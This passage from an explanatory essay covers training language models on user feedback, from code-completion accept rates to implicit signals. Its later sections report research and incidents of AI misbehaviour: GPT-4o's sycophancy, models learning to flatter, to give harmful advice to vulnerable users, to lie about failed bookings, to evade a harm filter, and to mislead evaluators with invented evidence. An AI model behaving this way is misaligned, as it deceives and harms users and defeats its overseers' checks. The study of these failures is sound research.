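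A week is also a short test. The workshop on content ranking reported that effects on engagement at both Facebook and YouTube have reversed over months or years. People who talk to a character every evening for a week may be bored with it a few months later.

Two smaller experiments are relevant to user data in general. In the first, three annotators judged each pair of answers. Training a reward model raised its accuracy from 66.8% to about 71% on pairs where all three agreed, and it hardly mattered whether the training labels were unanimous. But when the team tested the same models on labels from one randomly chosen annotator, accuracy barely moved from 59%. Noisy labels were good enough for training, as in Clickture and Picture This, but too noisy to show that training had worked. A user's reaction also comes from only one person, so a test built from such reactions could hide a real improvement.

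In the second, the team removed all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them, so the model couldn't reward emojis. The chatbot's emoji use still increased during reinforcement learning, from 0.2 to 0.48 per answer. Nie and colleagues found that the chatbot was copying the style of earlier answers in its training conversations. This resembles the exposure loop in search, because a new chatbot trained on the log can pick up an old chatbot's habits even if no user ever approved of them.

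Another team at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues, had already trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would receive a "love" reaction (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). The reward combined this model's score with scores for helpfulness and safety. Love reactions rose by 28% in a live test, but the team reported reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. They had to balance the three scores carefully to limit this.

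### Accepted and rejected code

Companies that make code editors can train their models without a reward model because programmers react to so many suggestions. Cursor, one such company, has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next change as she types and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor releases new versions of Tab throughout the day and trains on which suggestions users accept or reject. Collecting the reactions to a new version takes an hour and a half to two hours, according to ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale*.

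An unwanted suggestion interrupts the programmer, so Cursor wanted Tab to stay quiet unless she was likely enough to accept. A suitable reward can teach this. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns three points, a rejected one costs one point and silence scores zero. If she will accept with probability p, a suggestion earns on average

3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1.

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training favours silence below that point. A larger penalty for rejections would raise the threshold.

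Cursor released the resulting model on 12 September 2025, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Cursor reports that the new model makes 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accept them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changes. A programmer who used to see 1,000 suggestions and accept 250 would now see 790 and accept about 253. She benefits because she rejects fewer suggestions, about 537 instead of 750.

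Accepting a line of code is better evidence of quality than giving a chatbot a thumbs-up, because the programmer has to work with the code afterwards. Accepted code may still be wrong, since she may accept a suggestion that is only nearly what she wants, or find a bug an hour later. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12% higher acceptance rate for the company's Copilot assistant and a 20% increase in characters that programmers accepted and then kept. Code that programmers later delete is less likely to raise the second measure.

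Rejections can be less clear than acceptances. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method in which the editor records a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. If someone spends 15 seconds reading a good suggestion, the editor therefore records a rejection.

### Complaints and praise in conversation

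Most chat answers have no accept button, but people often react in their next message. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for such reactions in two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. WildChat users had free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their chats. LMSYS users were on a website for comparing chatbots, so many were testing the models.

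Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand and divided negative feedback into four kinds: rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake, pointing out a mistake and explaining how to fix it, and asking for something the answer had left out. The user's second message contained feedback in 30 of the 34 WildChat conversations and 43 of the 74 LMSYS conversations. The LMSYS share is probably too high to represent LMSYS as a whole, because those conversations came from an earlier dataset about feedback. Negative feedback was common in both collections, especially later in a conversation, and praise was rare.

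Finding these messages automatically was harder. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, label whole conversations, 61% of the messages it marked as feedback were feedback, and it found only 36% of the feedback that people had found. Newer models may do better, but anyone who trains on automatically detected complaints has to allow for errors in both the detection and the complaints.

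Praise was a more serious problem in LMSYS, where the requests that led to it were of lower quality than average. Many came from users who were trying to get a model to break its safety rules and praised it to encourage it. In WildChat, the praised requests had the highest quality of all, so the value of praise as evidence can depend on the product. Chatbots refused fewer than 3% of the sampled requests, so refusals don't explain most of the complaints.

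A complaint also contains information that a thumbs-down lacks. A developer who reads "Could you label the y-axis?" learns what was missing. Liu and colleagues gave a stronger model the original request, the disappointing answer and the complaint, and had it write a better answer. For comparison, they had the same model answer the original request from scratch. A reward model then compared the two answers. The answers that used the complaint won 48% of the time when the reward model was given the complaint, and 19% when it was given only the original request.

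The complaints therefore added little to what the stronger model could do without them. Training on the improved answers helped on MTBench, a set of short questions that people wrote to test chatbots, but not on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests.

One possible reason, given the 19% figure, is that a complaint often reveals a wish that the original request didn't mention. Adding a y-axis label improves the answer for someone who wants one, but a model trained on many such corrections may learn to add things that other people never wanted.

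### Liking an answer and acting on it

Copying has the opposite problem to praise, because it is often missing when people are satisfied. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to correct for this by treating each copy as the product of two things:

copied = liked × acted.

Each term is 1 or 0. A copy appears in the log only if the user liked the answer and was inclined to use it.

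Suppose people like 60 of 100 recipes and 60 of 100 friendly chats. They copy half of the recipes they like, but only one in 20 of the chats they like. The log then contains 30 copied recipes and three copied chats. A developer who treated every uncopied answer as a failure would conclude that the recipes succeeded ten times as often as the chats.

A better approach is to estimate the probability that someone liked an answer she didn't copy. In this example, users liked 30 of the 70 uncopied recipes (43%) and 57 of the 97 uncopied chats (59%). Wang and colleagues train two predictors together, one for liking and one for acting, and use them to calculate this probability for each answer. An uncopied chat here would count as 0.59 of a good answer and 0.41 of a bad one. They prove that if these probabilities are correct, the training loss is on average the same as if the developer knew everyone's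 real opinion.

The two percentages are hard to estimate because the log contains only their product. A copy rate of 3% could mean that 60% of people like the answer and 5% of those copy it, or that 5% like it and 60% of those copy it. The formulas treat the two predictors symmetrically, so swapping them would fit the log equally well. Telling them apart requires other information. Search engines had a similar problem separating position from relevance, and solved it by moving results to different positions. A chat company could ask a random sample of users whether they liked the answer.

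The method also relies on two assumptions about people. The first is that people who like a given answer are as likely to act as people who don't. The second is that copying an answer always means approval. But someone may copy a wrong answer to show a friend how bad it is, and a programmer may copy code before finding out that it doesn't run. Wang and colleagues mention mistaken clicks as a problem for future work.

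They tested the method on simulated reactions. They took three public datasets of answers rated by people or an AI model, hid the ratings, and used a formula to generate reactions from those ratings. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the hidden ratings that each reward model explained.

| Dataset | Treating every missing reaction as dislike | Best rival method | Wang and colleagues |
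|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Treating silence as dislike clearly did badly, and several existing corrections recovered most of the loss. But in the simulation, the chance that a user would react depended only on whether the answer was good. It didn't differ between recipes and friendly chats, though that difference was the problem that motivated the method. The results are therefore encouraging about missing reactions in general, but the case where reaction rates vary by type of conversation still needs a test on real logs with a known answer.

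### Mouse movements and gaze

Users who neither rate nor copy an answer still have to read it. Chang and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to ask chatbots about topics that interested them. After quality checks, 59 workers and 1,336 interactions remained. In 695 of these, the worker saw two answers side by side and said which was better. The researchers recorded the mouse's position about ten times a second and, at the same rate, used the worker's webcam to estimate where she was looking.

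People tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and to read more of it. With long answers the mouse followed their eyes fairly closely, because they had to scroll, but with short answers it often stayed still while they read.

The researchers then tried to predict each worker's choice. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Text of the answers only | 55.5% |
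| Selected measures, without the mouse | 60.9% |
| Selected measures, without gaze | 62.7% |
| Selected measures, with both | 64.2% |
| All measures, with no selection | 60.7% |

The text-only figure is low partly because all the answers came from capable models and the workers weren't experts on the topics. The 64.2% is probably too high because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful measures using all the data, including the choices they later used for testing. The result in the last row avoids this problem and is still about five percentage points higher than the text-only result. Some of the measures also cover moments when workers were typing the next question, as ordinary users do, or marking their preference, which ordinary users don't usually do.

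Chang and colleagues used the predictions to train eight small language models by direct preference optimisation, then had GPT-4.1-mini score the answers from 1 to 10. Predictions from text raised the average score by 0.12, and predictions that used mouse data but not gaze raised it by 0.35. Adding gaze reduced the gain to 0.19, although it had made the predictions more accurate. The workers' own stated preferences raised the score by only 0.11. The researchers attribute this small gain to the training method, which could give more weight to confident predictions but had no confidence figures for the stated preferences. The result is therefore not evidence that mouse data reflects workers' preferences better than their own statements do.

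Unlike InstructGPT's reward model, this one needs someone to read each new answer, because it can't give a score without her mouse movements.

### When users can't check the result

Better ways of interpreting users' reactions can't help if the users are mistaken. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested this with small language models that worked on simulated tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted.

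In the first task, a model with 0.6 billion parameters had to find and buy a suitable product in a simulated shop, and simulated customers reacted to what it bought. The model initially scored 13 out of 100. When the judge was told whether each purchase was right, the score rose to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, the score reached 55 in a week, then fell to 27 by the end of the second.

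Kongsilp also tried a separate judge, a second small model that read the customer's reaction and stayed fixed during each run. With customers who behaved like real people, this judge scored polite disappointment as success. One customer who got nothing wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left, and the judge gave the attempt full marks. In three of the five runs, the model learned from such attempts on the first night and stopped buying anything, so its scores collapsed to 0–3.

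The next version of the judge first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict on the result. It mistook only 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, down from 15.8%. After two weeks, four of five runs scored 53–60, close to the fully informed judge's 63. By day 60, those four had fallen to 9–22, though very few of their lessons were wrong. They were learning from only about two attempts a day, and Kongsilp couldn't say whether this caused the decline.

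The second task was customer service for an airline and a shop. The simulated customers saw the conversation but not the company's database, so a customer couldn't tell whether the agent had changed her booking. The judge identified the customers' thanks correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted had failed. The larger of the two models, with 1.7 billion parameters, fell from completing 25% of airline tasks to 2% in a month. With a judge that checked the database, the same model rose from 28% to 35%. Its performance on other tasks fell in both cases, so learning from customers doesn't account for all of the decline.

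Kongsilp advises learning from a user's verdict only when the user could check the result. The experiments used simulated users and models that were tiny by current standards, with only three runs of each kind in the second task, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over. But the advice rests on a simpler argument, that a reaction can't contain information the user didn't have.

How well users can judge a response helps explain the differences between the signals in this section. A programmer can read a one-line suggestion before accepting it, and someone chatting with a character for fun is the best judge of whether she is enjoying herself. But a person who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction usually can't check the answer, so her thumbs-up may mean only that she found it clear and reassuring.

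### Permission to use conversations

In late 2025, the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let each company use conversations with its consumer chatbot to improve its models unless the user changed a setting. Anthropic had adopted this practice only that August, when it began asking users to choose, with a switch already set to allow training. All three excluded business customers' data from training by default.

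Under all three policies, a user who had switched training off could still share a conversation for training by sending feedback on an answer. A thumbs-up could therefore give the company the conversation as well as the rating.

These choices affect what the models learn as well as people's privacy. Business users and people who opt out are largely missing from the training data, and they may want different things than the people who remain. Propensity weighting can't fully correct for their absence, just as it can't for images that a search engine never shows.

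Using behaviour such as mouse movement also raises a question of consent, since people don't think of it as sharing information. Chang and colleagues obtained their workers' consent, and they warn that research like theirs may encourage companies to track users without it. Kongsilp's nightly training suggests an alternative, in which a small model learns on the user's own device and her reactions never leave it.

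## Where users' approval misled language models

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Four days later it started to withdraw the update because it had made the chatbot sycophantic. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

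### How the update reached users

OpenAI updates a model like GPT-4o by training it to imitate good answers and then using reinforcement learning. The reward combines scores for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and OpenAI chooses how much each one counts. The April update added a score based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher training data and changes to the model's memory of earlier conversations.

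Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but such changes can still do harm when combined. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and a flattering one scores 0.6. The company then adds two new scores, each giving the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

| How much each score counts | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
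| Main reward 80%, one new score 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Main reward 60%, two new scores 20% each | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Either new score alone leaves the honest answer ahead, but with both of them training favours flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on prepared sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, choices between pairs of answers and usage. These users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured it.

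OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The trial was a poor check on the training because both used thumbs-up ratings. If flattery earns more thumbs-ups, it will raise the reward in training and then make the trial look like a success.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

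OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when user trials looked good. It also said it would give more weight to testers' impressions and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had already promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight in the feedback it collects and uses.

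### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

OpenAI knew that the update had added user ratings to the reward, that the new model was noticeably more sycophantic, and that its tests had missed this. It was less sure about the cause. It first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a second account, published on 2 May, it called its explanation an "early assessment" in which each of the changes "may have played a part".

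OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought user ratings had "likely" amplified the problem, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

Testing these explanations would require training the same model without the ratings and comparing the two. OpenAI did not report such a comparison or say how much weight the ratings had. The episode is strong evidence that a model can please users in a trial and still be worse for them, but weaker evidence that the thumbs-up button was the main reason.

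### Simulated users who rewarded bad advice

A controlled experiment had given some warning five months earlier. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on conversations with simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation. The researchers repeated the training over several rounds with new conversations.

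They built four situations in which a user might reward a bad answer:

- *Therapy.* The user wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again, and likes being encouraged.
- *Booking.* The user asks for a ticket, but the booking system returns an error that only the chatbot can see. The user dislikes hearing about errors.
- *Advice.* The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and rates the chatbot well if the first experience is pleasant.
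- *Politics.* The user likes answers that agree with their opinions.

Llama had already been through safety training, and at first it behaved well in most of these conversations. Within a few rounds it was encouraging drug use and telling users that failed bookings had gone through. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

These users were built to reward bad behaviour, so it isn't very surprising that the model learned it. In a more important test, which used therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users easy to exploit and had the rest reward good advice. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% and behaved well with everyone else.

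The reward encourages this targeting. A model that gives everyone good advice pleases 98 of every 100 users. If it can identify the other two from what they write, it can please all 100 by giving those two the harmful advice they reward. The model used clues in users' descriptions of themselves, and the effect did not depend on telling it that they were gullible. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, so 2% would have been ten million people, though nobody knows what share of users would actually reward harmful advice.

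Existing benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language missed much of this behaviour. Models' scores often hardly changed after training, and they did not change at all when 2% of users were exploitable. A benchmark is unlikely to contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent this by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. The examples had little effect on the harmful therapy advice, even when they made up 75% of the data, but they did improve the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was.

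They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it classified as harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking conversations, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter was less likely to flag this as harmful, so those conversations stayed in the training data.

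Later work supports parts of this. Kongsilp's small model also got worse when it was trained on thanks from simulated airline customers. GPT-4o became more sycophantic after an update that added real users' ratings to the reward, although OpenAI only suspected a connection. Neither case tested the most worrying result, that a model can learn to single out vulnerable people. Williams and colleagues did not use real users, partly because exposing people to such a model raises ethical problems.

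### Convincing evaluators without being correct

Paid evaluators can make similar mistakes when they have little time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who had the story in front of them, were given three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, ten university students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it on their own tests.

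For each task, the people judged answers that models gave to 250 problems before and after RLHF. The story task used two reward models, one trained on people's general preferences between chatbots and the other on judgements of arguments about these stories. The program task rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, as a simple stand-in for a hurried human check.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' errors, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
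|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Stories, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely made the models' answers more correct, but people approved them more often. With the specific reward model, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They put in at least as much time as before. The readers used their full three minutes on answers from both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

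The trained models made better arguments for wrong answers. They invented more believable evidence, including statistics, and contradicted themselves less. Their programs were harder to read, so the students tended to run a few simple tests instead. Some wrong programs passed every test a student wrote.

### A dispute about the cause

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these results and found serious problems with the story task. The reward models did not receive the story, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded right. The program that trained the language model also cut each story to a small part of its length. By GPT-4o's estimate, the remaining text was not enough to answer the question in about 86–88% of cases, and in those cases the model could raise its score only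 by sounding more convincing.

They repeated the training with the general reward model, full stories, a newer version of Llama and a prompt that asked the model to reason first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original setup. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall, so the older model may also have contributed to the original result.

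Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluations. They found that the program task also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not test how much this mattered. Wen and colleagues told them that the design intentionally limited information, since human judges often have limited information too, but the original paper had not mentioned this.

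The critique casts doubt on whether ordinary RLHF misleads people as much as the table suggests, but the finding that people approved more wrong answers still stands. The critique also clarifies that training produced persuasion when the reward could not depend on the truth. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction and can't check the answer is much like a reward model that wasn't given the story. Chandna and colleagues also accept the general risk, and say that training on user feedback has already misled people in real products. Carroll had helped to lead the experiment with simulated users.

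### Whether people prefer sycophantic answers

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether people dislike flattery in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

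In two of the experiments, people imagined being one of these posters and read a reply that either supported them or said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight exchanges. The table shows how much higher or lower the answers were after a sycophantic response. Most questions used a scale from 1 to 7, and the trust scores ran from 0 to 7.

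| Outcome | First imagined dispute study (804 people) | Second imagined dispute study (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in its ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

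The differences in quality ratings are fairly small, roughly 9–15%. But reinforcement learning can exploit a small, consistent difference, because a model that flatters everyone benefits from it on every answer. People's views of the dispute changed more than their opinion of the chatbot. When they wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received a sycophantic response apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

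The second study also told some people that the reply came from a human and others that it came from an AI. Those told it was an AI trusted it less and rated its replies lower, but its flattery influenced them just as much. Labelling an answer as AI-generated thus seems to offer little protection against flattery. A friendlier or more mechanical tone also made no significant difference to people's views of the dispute.

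In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable. They had no neutral version, because people often took neutral replies as support. This is an important limit on the comparison, since people may have disliked being condemned as much as they liked being supported.

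In the third experiment, nobody knew who had been in the right. Some participants may have behaved well, and for them the supportive chatbot would have been more accurate. The experiments also measured intentions after a single reading or conversation, and all the participants lived in the United States. The results show that people rate agreement more highly than disapproval, but not how they would rate tactful criticism or whether they would still be pleased a month later.

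### Ratings in real conversations

Real ratings suggest the same. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. The researchers looked for conversations that might lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. They called this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what someone went on to believe or do.

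The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher for personal subjects such as relationships. In some conversations, Claude endorsed people's elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it wrote complete messages to romantic partners, which people appeared to send unchanged.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-ups than usual. This was true for all three kinds.

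This comparison uses real ratings from ordinary users, unlike the experiments on simulated users. But it doesn't show that users approved of an answer because of its harmful part. Meta's team had found that the balance of positive and negative reactions varied a lot between topics, and people may rate answers more generously in personal conversations. The few users who rate answers may also differ from the rest. Sharma and colleagues point out that some people may have a lasting wish to defer to someone else, in which case the ratings would reflect what those people want.

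Some people later regretted acting on what Claude had written. After sending messages it had drafted for them, they wrote things like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given when the draft first appeared would have recorded only that it looked good at the time.

### Why an answer is different from a photograph

If a thousand people searching for "windmill" click a photograph of a lighthouse, their clicks give it the wrong label. A search engine that ranks by clicks can then move the photograph to the top of the results, but the picture itself stays the same. Training a language model on users' approval changes the answers it produces, and those answers can affect how accurately people judge them.

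If a share q of a model's answers are right, and people approve right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, then

approval = q × a + (1 − q) × b.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and people approve 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. They then approve 60% of all answers. Training could raise this to 70% by making 75% of the answers right, or by getting people to approve 60% of the wrong answers without making any more of them right. A developer who sees only the approval rate can't tell which happened. Wen and colleagues could, because they knew which answers were correct, and most of the change they measured was in how often people approved wrong answers.

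Collecting more ratings or clicks doesn't correct for a weakness that people share. A picture looks the same to everyone and can appeal only to the weaknesses its content happens to match, while a chatbot can respond to what a particular person has just said about herself.

### Giving ratings less weight

The simplest remedy is to make users' ratings a smaller part of the reward. In the invented example with two new scores, the honest answer still gets the higher reward as long as those scores together count for less than a third of the total. OpenAI's belief that the main reward had been limiting sycophancy is consistent with this. Meta's developers went further and did not use their predictions of users' reactions in reinforcement learning at all.

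No published comparison shows how much weight user ratings can safely have in a real product, or how much usefulness a company would lose by lowering it. In the experiment with simulated users, harmful advice survived even when three-quarters of the training data consisted of general safety examples. The therapy conversations were still scored by users who liked bad advice. Limiting the overall weight of ratings may therefore do little for subjects that the other scores don't cover.

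### Checking answers against the facts

Better evidence supports expert or factual checks. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were correct. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. Chandna and colleagues got their large improvement in accuracy partly by letting the reward model read the story. In Kongsilp's airline experiment, the same small model improved when the judge checked the database instead of relying on customers' thanks.

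Such checks are expensive. Wen and colleagues could use them because earlier researchers had collected reliable answers from people who worked without time limits. For many personal questions, no database of answers exists. An expert who reads one side of a quarrel between sisters can judge whether the advice considered the other sister, but not who was right.

A second model is cheaper than an expert but may favour the same answers as users. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher.

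Experts are also useful for testing a finished model. OpenAI's testers, for example, noticed a problem that didn't show up in the numbers. That was a single case, and people's vague unease must sometimes be wrong. But the testers' opinion didn't depend on the ratings used in training, so it was a better check than another count of thumbs-ups. New tests for sycophancy should also help if, unlike the older benchmarks that Williams and colleagues tried, they include conversations like those in the training data.

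### Waiting for the outcome

A company can also ask people what they think of a response later, once they know how things turned out. Someone who liked a message when Claude wrote it may feel differently after her partner replies.

The evidence for this remedy is mostly indirect. The regrets that Sharma and colleagues found show that opinions can change, and YouTube's experience with tabloid-style videos shows that early and late measurements can give opposite results. OpenAI gave no results when it promised to emphasise long-term satisfaction.

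Much depends on what the company measures. Return visits are easy to count, but people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues said they were more likely to return to the sycophantic chatbot, so rewarding return visits could encourage flattery too. Asking users whether the advice worked is a more direct measure of its usefulness, but few will answer, and a couple may make up or break up for unrelated reasons.

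Waiting also gives the model more time to influence the person who will judge it. Williams and colleagues trained models on conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps, but the training was unstable. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for pursuing distant rewards improve. A later rating is safer as a test of a finished model than as a reward, because a model that wasn't trained on the rating has had no chance to learn how to get a good one.
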